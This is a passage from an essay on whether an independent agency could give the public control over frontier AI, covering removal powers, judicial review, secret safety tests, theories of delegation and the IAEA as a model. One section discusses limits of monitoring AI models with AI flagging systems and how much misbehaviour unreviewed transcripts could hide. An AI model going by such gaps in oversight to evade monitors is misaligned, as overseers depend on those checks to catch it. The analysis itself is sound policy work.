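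If the President can dismiss the agency's heads, as *Slaughter* now allows for most agencies, he will replace them with people who set the rules at 8. Both houses prefer 6, but they can undo the change only if two thirds of each votes to override his veto. Now suppose voters replace him with a president who wants 2. A protected agency at 6 would be stricter than the new president, the House or the Senate wants, so it would loosen its rules to 5, where the Senate would block any further loosening. If the new president could dismiss its heads, the agency would go straight to 2, and his veto would keep it there.

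| Who is president | Heads protected from dismissal | Heads the President can dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| One who wants 8 | 6 | 8 |
| One who wants 2 | 5 | 2 |

In this example, the election moves policy by one point under a protected agency and by six points under a removable one. Chief Justice Roberts might see the larger swing as voters getting what they chose. Developers who take a year to build a model would find that swing hard to plan for, and a removable agency leaves policy further from what Congress wants under both presidents. But these results depend on the agency's preference being moderate. If its staff had wanted 8, protecting them would not have restrained the first president.

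Congress can limit drift by changing what happens when nobody agrees on a new law. Ordinarily, the agency's policy stays in place. But if the original law has a sunset clause, it expires unless Congress renews it, and the limits go back to 0. When the first president asks for a renewal, the House can offer him a law that strictly fixes the policy at 3 and refuse anything else. He would sign it, because 3 is closer to 8 than 0 is. Yearly budgets give Congress similar leverage, because an agency without money can't inspect anybody. Both tools favour whoever wants the least regulation, since nobody who wants stricter limits gains by threatening to abolish them. They can therefore restrain an overzealous agency but are almost useless for getting a timid one to act.

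### Afterwards: the courts

Statutes such as the Administrative Procedure Act let federal courts review agency actions, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains. How much this restrains an agency depends on whether judges accept its reading of the law. For forty years they usually did, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), which required courts to accept any reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute by the agency in charge of it.

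The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A federal agency had told herring boats to pay for the government observers they carried, which could cost about $710 a day. The law allowed the agency to require observers but didn't say who should pay for them in that fishery. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider the agency's view, and Congress can still expressly leave a term for an agency to define. At the oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan asked the lawyers to imagine a law on AI that left gaps, and suggested that Congress would want people who understood AI to fill them.

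The Fable 5 order involved such a gap. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce's rules treat the "release" of a technology to a foreigner as an export. In 2016 the department wrote that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and a Fable user never sees the model's code or weights, the numbers that make it work. Without *Chevron*, a judge would owe the department's broader reading no special deference. But *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and export law exempts most decisions from review under that act. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), an appeals court held that Congress had ruled out judicial review when the government moved files for 3D-printed guns from one export list to another. Courts may therefore be unable to apply *Loper Bright*'s stricter rule for agencies in the kind of case where it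 would matter most for AI.

Judges defer to agencies much more on facts than on law. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that courts should be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The two lawsuits over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic show the difference. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim." The statute required sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that a company openly enforcing its contract terms was not an adversary.

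A month later, an appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation (The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). It also found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the danger, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Legislators who want courts to restrain an AI agency would do well to define narrowly when it can act, because judges are less likely to question its evidence.

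Germany's Constitutional Court took a different approach to the European Central Bank, which has even stronger legal protection. From 2015 the bank bought more than €2 trillion of bonds, mostly government debt, to raise inflation towards its target. A group of Germans sued, arguing that the bank was exceeding its powers, which took decisions away from the parliament they had elected and so weakened their right to vote. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the purchases in 2018. In May 2020 the German judges voted seven to one to reject that ruling. They held that the bank had not shown that it had weighed the programme's effects on savers, house prices and other matters outside monetary policy. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part within three months unless the European Central Bank supplied that reasoning.

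The European Central Bank passed documents, some of them confidential, to the German government and parliament, and in July 2020 parliament declared itself satisfied. After five years the challengers had won an explanation, which is the first part of accountability in Bovens's sense, but the purchasing policy did not change. The ruling also put a national court in conflict with the EU's highest court. If courts in all 27 member states did the same, the European Commission's recall of an AI model could be valid in one country and disputed in another.

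### A halt order based on secret tests

Suppose government testers find that a newly released model can break into the control systems of water plants. The agency orders the developer to switch the model off but classifies the results, because publishing them would show attackers what to try. This secrecy is reasonable, but it would still keep most of the checks on the agency from working.

The public would probably learn about the halt but not the reason for it. Anthropic itself announced the June directive, and the letter that Bloomberg published four days later gave no reasons. If the agency stopped a model still in training, outsiders might not hear about it at all, because there would be no customers to notice.

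The developer could contest the order, but it would have to do so without seeing the classified evidence. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but that it could withhold classified evidence. A judge can read the classified evidence privately, but nobody on the developer's side could tell her, for example, that the testers had given the model a password that real attackers would not have. Another difficulty, Rozenshtein points out, is that the June order may have barred some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from the model they needed to fix.

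A developer may also prefer to negotiate, since it will need the government's goodwill for its next model. Anthropic sent officials to Washington to talk to the White House, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and asked the court to vacate the order, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A week later the government withdrew the controls, which left Legion with little to sue about.

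The Pentagon case is a fair guide to how long a contested order takes. The Defense Secretary issued his formal determination on 3 March 2026. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend it, noting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the court agreed to speed up the case, heard arguments on 19 May and ruled on 25 September, 206 days after the determination. In November the government was still opposing Anthropic's request for the full court to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

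That is more than twice as long as the 12 weeks between Fable 5 and its successor. On the Pentagon timetable, a developer that won its case would regain the right to sell a model it had already replaced. American courts can still decide such a dispute if it is likely to recur and would always end before a court could rule. A ruling would help with the next halt but would not recover lost sales. Courts can also move faster when they doubt the government, as Judge Lin did when she froze the other designation in March. But she had a public quarrel to examine, and a judge with a classified test report would have much less to go on.

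### An approval that should not have happened

Suppose the agency makes the opposite mistake. Three of its ten testers think that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but the director sides with the other seven and approves the model. Nobody challenges the decision. The developer wanted the approval, the three testers can't speak publicly because the results are classified, and the people who might die in an outbreak don't know they have reason to object.

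Even if the disagreement leaked, American courts would probably not hear a challenge. A person who sues must show that the decision has injured her or is about to. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously turned away doctors who objected to FDA decisions that had made the abortion pill mifepristone easier to obtain. The doctors did not prescribe the drug and could not show that the decisions had harmed them. A citizen facing a slightly higher risk of a pandemic would have an even weaker claim. Secrecy also makes injury harder to prove. In 2013 the Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law from lawyers and journalists, partly because they could not prove that the government would intercept their calls. American courts do not recognise the kind of claim that let German voters challenge their central bank. Germany's Constitutional Court treats the right to vote as something an overreaching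 institution can violate.

Other bodies can sometimes check an agency when courts won't. In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although ten of its eleven outside advisers had voted that the main trial did not show it worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. Three advisers resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and congressional investigators later criticised the approval. The manufacturer dropped the drug in 2024. All of this took about two and a half years and depended on the trial results and the advisers' vote being public.

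| | Halt order based on classified tests | Wrongful approval based on classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds out | The developer, its customers and soon the press | The agency's staff and perhaps the developer |
| Who can contest it | The developer and possibly customers, without the secret evidence | Probably nobody in court; cleared members of Congress if someone tells them |
| How long a review takes | Weeks for a first ruling, over six months for a judgment | No fixed time, and possibly only after a disaster |
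| Whether the model is still current | Probably not | Perhaps not, but the harm may already have happened |

An agency has a reason to approve AI models if it faces lawsuits and hearings when it halts them but no challenge when it approves them. The FDA has the opposite incentive, but the people harmed by a drug it approved are often identifiable patients who took a known pill. Investigators may never trace an outbreak to a particular model, and the agency would then escape blame for approving it.

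### Reasons, reviewers and expiry dates

The agency could publish more than it usually admits it can. After the June directive, Just Security wanted the Commerce Department to explain the threat, the steps that would remove it, and how likely other models were to have similar weaknesses. An agency enforcing a statutory limit could also publish a model's score on a secret set of hacking exercises, because the score would show attackers that the model was capable but not how to use it. It should also publish scores for the models it approves and how many testers disagreed. A narrow vote on a widely used model might attract the attention of a congressional committee.

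Where even a summary would be dangerous, outsiders with security clearances could read the full file. In some British national security cases, cleared lawyers called special advocates see the secret evidence and argue against it, though they generally can't discuss it with the person they represent. An AI agency would also need cleared scientists, who could repeat the tests within days. They should review approvals as well as halts, since approvals have no natural opponent. The workload would be manageable, since five companies that each released a major model every three months would need twenty approvals a year.

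An American precedent suggests that such reviewers can matter. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose five members have security clearances, then examined the programme. It reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States. When the law behind the programme expired in June 2015, Congress replaced it with one that ended the mass collection. But the board had examined the programme only after the leak, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

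The expiry date worked in that case because officials needed a new vote in Congress. Expiry is a much weaker check when the official who issued an order can renew it alone. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president extends them, and every president since Jimmy Carter has extended the emergency Carter declared over Iran in 1979. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, since the Secretary of Commerce could renew his own final orders. A stronger rule would let an agency halt a model for 30 days on its own and require the cleared reviewers or a judge to agree to anything longer. If they had not decided by then, the developer could put the model back on sale.

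Approvals could also expire. If the agency had to approve each model again after six months, it would have to look at how people had used the model, even if nobody had complained. Many models would have a successor by then, but customers often keep using the old one. Developers would object that no business wants to build on a product that might lose its licence. Expiry would not stop people from using copies of a model whose weights anyone can download, so reviewers would have to finish checking those models before release.

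## Does delegating to an agency count as collective control?

Expiry dates, cleared reviewers and committee hearings all help outsiders correct an agency. Whether they give the public control of frontier AI depends on what control means. Collective control is the power of a public, acting together, to set the direction of something and to change it. A simple argument concludes that delegation preserves this power:

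1. A public controls something if it sets its direction and could change that direction.
2. A statute written by the public's representatives sets the agency's direction.
3. The legislature could change the statute.
4. So the public controls the agency, and through it whatever the agency controls.

In everyday life, people can delegate work and still control the result. A woman who hires an architect controls the design of her house without drawing any plans, because she tells him what she wants and can dismiss him. But an AI agency would work for a whole population that disagrees about what it wants, and its insulation from political pressure would make it hard to dismiss.

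### Influence that imposes a direction

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), the Princeton political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people control their government when they have influence over it and that influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. Influence alone is not enough. If people demanded a halt to AI after every alarming headline and lost interest a week later, they would affect what an AI agency did without steering it in any particular direction.

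Pettit wants citizens to share this influence equally, but he doesn't expect them all to like the results. Pettit (2019) proposes a "tough-luck" test in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*. When the state decides against you, you should be able to see the decision as bad luck rather than the act of someone hostile or indifferent to you. If a statute lets no model complete more than 20% of a set of hacking exercises, a developer whose model completes 23% can accept a halt as bad luck. Anthropic could not easily do so in June 2026, because it had been feuding with the administration and the letter gave no reasons. The test also protects people harmed by an approval. They could accept a limit they had an equal chance to influence, but not an exception for a favoured company.

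The philosopher Thomas Simpson objects that if the people can control the state, they have each individual in their power. Lovett and Pettit reply in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. The objection is strongest if "the people" means a single body that gives orders, but Pettit rejects that idea because some citizens never share the majority's will. He thinks of popular control as elections, courts, auditors and protests, open to everyone on equal terms, which together limit what any government can do.

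An independent agency can be part of a system of collective control. Pettit's seminar handout *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (2025) recommends independent bodies for jobs in which other officials have conflicting interests, such as running elections, setting interest rates and compiling statistics. He would not elect their members, because elections might give them the same conflict. This reasoning applies well to an AI agency, since a president who wants a lead over China has a conflict of interest when judging whether an American model is safe. But Pettit also requires a clear brief, transparent appointments and suitable checks, and he expects officials to explain their decisions publicly.

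### Whether the statute carries the public's wishes

A statute can give an agency clear direction that doesn't reflect what the public wants. In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, the philosopher János Kis (2009) imagines a voting machine that sometimes swaps the "yes" and "no" totals at random. The machine treats all voters equally, and a single ballot almost never decides a vote anyway, but voters would be right to feel insulted because their votes may be counted as the opposite of what they meant. Real elections count ballots as people mark them, but a vote can still end up working against what the voter wanted. If a citizen votes for a party because it promises a certain policy, and the party sincerely changes its mind in office, her vote has made that policy less likely.

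An agency adds another stage at which the public's wishes can be lost. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Congress writes into law what most people want on 80% of the questions that matter, the agency follows the law 90% of the time, and developers do what the agency requires 70% of the time. If these failures are unrelated, the models reflect the public's wishes in 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 50%, of cases. If the agency always followed the law, the figure would rise to 56%. If developers instead complied 90% of the time, it would rise to about 65%. With these figures, developers' noncompliance weakens public control more than the agency's departures from the law do, though people who worry about public control tend to concentrate on the agency's independence.

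Kis concludes that voters can control representatives only after the fact, by removing officials or overruling decisions, not by giving them instructions in advance.

### Control held in reserve

Most people will never think about an AI agency, and the simple argument doesn't depend on their doing so. Pettit distinguishes active protest from a "standby" form, in which citizens are ready to protest if they see an abuse. A driving instructor with her own brake pedal may not touch it for a whole lesson and still control the car. But she has to watch the road, know where the learner should be going, and have a working pedal that she would press in time if needed.

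The pedal is the difficulty for an insulated agency, because insulation makes correction slow on purpose. Let $d$ be the time a developer takes to build a model, $c$ the time the public needs to change the agency's rule, and $h$ the time before a mistake becomes irreversible. The rule influences developers only if it outlasts their work, so $c$ must exceed $d$. The public can correct a mistake only if $c$ is less than $h$. Both hold when

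$$d < c < h$$

Interest rate policy can satisfy this condition. Many wage contracts last a year or two, and bad policy usually takes several years to do lasting damage, so a law that takes three years to change could fall between the two. With AI, $d$ may be a year, while $h$ may be a few hours if a developer posts a model's weights for anyone to download, in which case no value of $c$ works.

Legislators could get round this by requiring a new law to loosen a limit but allowing a model to be stopped within a day. Developers could not then count on a government giving way, and a mistaken approval could still be reversed before many people had the model. Fast halts are easy to abuse, though, as critics say happened in June 2026. A wrongful halt can also do permanent harm, for example if patients die waiting for a treatment the model would have helped to find. That harm usually builds up slowly,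 which is a reason to keep emergency halts short.

### Ulysses and his crew

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and not to release him, however much he begs. He gives up control of himself for an hour in order to keep control of his life. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard image of self-binding in a 1979 book. According to his later *Ulysses Revisited*, people bind themselves by removing options, making them less attractive, delaying them, or avoiding learning about them. A public that expects to be tempted by a race with China might bind itself in a similar way, by delegating decisions to an agency insulated from political pressure.

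Elster later had second thoughts about applying the story of Ulysses to constitutions. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits much of the change to his late mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him that nobody in politics wants to tie his own hands, only other people's. Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He notes that Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears.

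The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the best-known case against the comparison with Ulysses in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998). As Kis reconstructs his view, Ulysses is one man, sane before he hears the song and deranged while he hears it, whereas a political community always contains many people who disagree in good faith. Suppose Congress passes a strict AI limit by a narrow majority, and five years later a narrow majority wants to relax it. Nothing shows that the earlier majority was the sane one. Waldron also objects that the crew carry out an exact order, while judges who apply an abstract principle use their own judgement and so are not merely carrying out someone else's will. The same would be true of AI commissioners. He adds that a compulsory delay would be enough if the only worry were a moment of panic.

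In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) describes asking his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. An AI commissioner would find that harder to judge than the crew did, because a president could send Congress the same bill to relax a limit whether the reason was that better safeguards had made it unnecessary or that the president wanted to beat a rival.

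Kis accepts Waldron's points about disagreement and independent judgement but defends self-binding on the ground that some procedures produce better decisions than others, even when everybody is sane. A legislator may know that voters are mistaken and still defer to them, honestly believing that the country would be worse off if the other party won. Judges who never face an election have no such reason to defer. Elected officials still choose the judges and can overrule them by amending the constitution.

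This defence carries over to AI better than the Ulysses story does, although Kis designed it for individual rights. He thinks ordinary policy mistakes need not raise a moral concern unless the loss is very great, and the losses that people fear from frontier AI are very great. But he also relies on people being able to go to court when a law violates their rights, and a person endangered by an AI agency's approval probably couldn't do that. The agency would need to give such people some other way to make it reconsider.

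The dissertation *Ulysses Rebound* denies both sides' assumption that a real commitment must be self-imposed. That might justify calling a constraint imposed by others a commitment, but it wouldn't show that the people it binds are in control. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, sets out Waldron's related point that people can democratically adopt an undemocratic policy.

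Waldron's objection is strongest against constitutional rules, which an ordinary majority can't change. An ordinary statute constrains later majorities much less, and if it came up for renewal every five years, no majority would bind its successors for long.

### Agents and trustees

Economists and political scientists use "principal" for the person who delegates. The principal expects an agent to follow his wishes, and a trustee to serve a purpose even against those wishes. A courier is an agent, while the guardian of a child's inheritance is a trustee, who should refuse if the child asks to spend it all on sweets.

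*Two Logics of Delegation* (Majone 2001) matches each kind of delegate to a reason for delegating. Governments that want to save time or obtain expertise need an agent. Governments that want others to believe a promise need a trustee, because others know that an obedient agent will abandon the promise as soon as the government does. In *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance*, published the same year, Majone advocates making the duties of a trustee the central principle for governing bodies such as independent central banks. Kenneth Rogoff's central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the public does, is a trustee in this sense.

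An example in Pettit's 2019 chapter suggests how a public can control a body whose job is to defy it. You spend too much on impulsive weekend trips, so you give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. On Friday evening you beg for it and he refuses. He has stopped you from going, but he hasn't imposed his own will on you, because you asked him to refuse and you can have the passport back next Friday.

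The friend holding your passport remains your instrument because your instruction is so precise that you would notice if he broke it, and because you can end the arrangement at short notice. If you had told him to let you travel only when it was good for you, and to keep the passport for ten years, he would be closer to a guardian. Similarly, a trustee for frontier AI could be an instrument of public control if it applied a published limit under a law that expired every few years. A trustee with a general duty to keep AI safe and no expiry date would mostly be using its own judgement.

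Pettit admits that the passport case differs from politics. Citizens never set up the state as you set up the arrangement with your friend, and each of them has to share control over the instructions with everyone else. He thinks equal influence can make up for this, though it is much harder to arrange than an agreement between friends.

Studies of the European Union suggest that delegates seldom fit either type neatly. Franchino (2002) analysed 601 provisions of EU law and found that lawmakers generally attached more constraints when they delegated for credibility than when they delegated for efficiency, the opposite of what Majone's theory would suggest. da Conceicao-Heldt (2016), in *Accountable to Whom and How*, argues that agents answer mainly to hierarchies, supervisors and courts, while trustees answer mainly to their peers and public reputation. The public therefore has less control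 over a trustee unless it pays attention to the trustee's reputation.

Skogstad (2008) studied what happens when the two roles conflict in the EU's regulation of genetically modified crops. Lawmakers expected elected governments to keep the final say, but in practice the system worked as trusteeship. The governments often lacked a large enough majority to accept or reject a crop, and the European Commission then approved it after a favourable opinion from the scientists. The same could easily happen with frontier AI. If elected officials must confirm each approval but can't agree, the testers' verdict would become the decision.

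### Five test cases

Suppose Congress could abolish an AI agency tomorrow, but nobody watches the agency. Its reports go unread and no committee calls its director. If the power to abolish the agency were enough for control, the public would control it completely, which can't be right. Someone also has to notice when the agency goes wrong. One committee with alert staff may be enough, as long as other people would hear about it if the committee raised an alarm.

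An agency locked in by a treaty has the opposite problem. The public watches the European Central Bank closely, but changing the treaty that guarantees its independence takes the agreement of all 27 EU members. If each government were 90% likely to agree to a change, independently of the others, the chance of unanimity would be 0.9²⁷, or about 6%. French voters approved the founding treaty by about 51% to 49% in September 1992, binding later voters as well as themselves. Nobody under 52 in late 2026 was old enough to vote then. A country could still leave the EU, as Britain did, but that gives its voters control over their membership, not over the bank.

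Suppose an agency always does what the public wants, but only because its commissioners happen to share the public's priorities. If they didn't, they would ignore the public. Pettit's 2019 chapter considers a committee of this kind, whose decisions are all acceptable to the citizens. He thinks it still holds them in its power, because nothing forces it to decide that way. A survey showing that people approve of an AI agency's decisions would therefore be weak evidence that they control it, since it wouldn't show whether the decisions would change if the public changed its mind. But if elected officials keep choosing commissioners who share the public's priorities, the agreement isn't luck, and the public influences the agency slowly through those appointments.

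An agency that sees only what developers show it might obey its statute perfectly and still miss dangerous models. Suppose developers build ten dangerous models but submit honest results for only three. The agency blocks those three, and the other seven reach the market. The public controls the agency in this case, but companies still control most frontier AI, even if the simple argument is sound. Giving the agency power to search records and interview staff, with penalties for hiding results, would help more than any change in who can dismiss the director.

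Officials may also fail to understand what they are shown. Majone told a European Commission seminar that the Commission lacked the expertise to judge the choices its scientific advisers made, so nobody clearly took responsibility if something went wrong. He preferred to make the head of an agency responsible for both assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. That gives the public one person to blame, but it combines two jobs that Thomas Christiano's division of labour between citizens and experts would separate.

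Finally, an agency might rely on AI systems it can't check. Testing a frontier model can produce millions of transcripts, far more than people can read, so the agency has an AI system flag the suspicious ones. Staff can check the flagged transcripts, but the danger is that the system missed others. If staff read a random sample of 3,000 unflagged transcripts and found nothing wrong, that would show only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 are bad. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 500 hours, which an agency could manage. To bring the limit down to 1 in a million, staff would have to read three million, which is about 250 years of full-time work for one person. These limits also hold only if staff recognise misbehaviour when they read it.

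An agency that uses AI systems to test AI models would hand part of its judgement to a system that nobody elected or understands, and perhaps to the firm it is supposed to regulate. Legislators can't check most human experts either, but people can question an expert, and rivals with different training and loyalties can contradict her. AI systems from a handful of companies may share the same blind spots, and one of those companies may have built the model being tested.

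### Four conditions and four designs

These cases suggest four conditions for saying that a public controls frontier AI through an agency:

- Direction: elected representatives have set an aim precise enough for outsiders to notice a departure from it, and the agency follows it because they set it.
- Knowledge: the agency can find out what developers are doing, and somebody independent of both can find out what the agency is doing.
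- Revocability: ordinary politics can change the agency's aims or its leaders.
- Timely effect: a correction takes hold before the harm becomes permanent.

A design that fails one condition can't make up for it by doing well on the others. The table gives rough marks for how well the designs behind the four main views on an AI agency meet each condition.

| Design | Direction | Knowledge | Revocability | Timely effect |
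|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated agency told to keep AI safe | Weak, since "safe" is vague | Medium, if it can inspect developers and publishes reasons | Medium, since it takes a new law | Medium: the agency can act fast, but the public can't correct it fast |
| Elected officials decide, as in the FRONTIER Act | Medium, since voters choose a president on many issues | Medium: evaluators examine developers, but provisional orders may stay secret | Strong | Medium: fast against imminent dangers, with no duty to act on distant ones |
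| Licensed private evaluators or an industry-run regulator | Medium, if Congress sets the thresholds | Strong if the evaluators publish, weak if developers choose and pay them | Medium, through licences | Weak, unless a failed test blocks release |
| Limit set by elected representatives, applied by experts | Strong | Medium: others can repeat the tests but may miss untested dangers | Strong, if the law expires unless renewed | Medium: it blocks models before release but goes out of date |

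Insulation lowers revocability, but the weakest marks come from vague aims and from evaluators who depend on developers or can't stop a model. The designs can also be combined. Private evaluators could supply the knowledge that a legislated limit needs, and an elected official could order short emergency halts for dangers the limit doesn't cover.

The mark for elected officials' revocability is generous, since voters have no such hold on a president in his second term.

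### Whose control?

Even if all four conditions held, an American agency would give control only to Americans. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was meant to keep the models from foreigners, who had no vote on it. Governments have faced this problem with nuclear energy.

In early 1946 the US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, then its second-ranking official, how the world could control atomic energy. The committee's scientific and industrial advisers, led by David Lilienthal and with Robert Oppenheimer as their leading physicist, thought inspections would fail. If countries could legally run plants that made bomb material, inspectors would have to guess their intentions, and few good scientists would want a career policing them. The advisers instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own or control the world's uranium, run the dangerous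 plants itself, and license countries to do the safer work. Any dangerous plant run by a country would then be a warning sign, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory.

The authority would have met the knowledge condition far better than any AI body does now, because its staff would have learned about the technology by doing the work. The closest equivalent for AI would be an international laboratory with the exclusive right to train models above a certain size.

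Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. Under his version, the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first, and his government refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never put it into effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

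Each side wanted the other to be bound first, much as one would expect from Seip's remark. The Soviet Union also objected partly because of who would control the authority. The United States could usually count on a majority in the UN of 1946, so Moscow would have seen an authority that decided by majority vote as an American one.

Governments did accept the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which has much less power. Each of its about 180 member states has one vote in a General Conference that meets every year, so India's vote counts the same as Iceland's, although India has more than 3,000 times as many people. A Board of Governors of 35 states holds most of the power. The outgoing board designates 13 of them, largely for their advanced nuclear technology, and the conference elects the other 22. The board appoints the director general with the conference's approval.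 The board usually decides by simple majority, and no state has a veto.

The IAEA can inspect a country only as far as an agreement with that country allows. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all their nuclear material, but for years the inspectors concentrated on what each government declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The agency then wrote a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but governments can choose not to sign it.

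When a country refuses to cooperate with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the agency's board can cut off its help and report the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. In 1993 North Korea refused the IAEA's demand for a special inspection of two sites, and the board reported the country to the Security Council. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and within three weeks Iran had suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

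Changing the agency is also slow. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the board to 43 seats. Two thirds of the members must accept it before it takes effect, and a quarter century later too few had done so.

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. But the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily and choose which sites to open. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so an AI agency that made the same exception for the leading powers would miss nearly all of the models it was meant to oversee.

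The two governments could instead sign a bilateral treaty and inspect each other's laboratories. That would need far fewer signatures than a world agency and could cover most frontier models. People in the other 190 or so countries would be safer if it worked, but they would have no more say over the limits it set than they had over the June directive.
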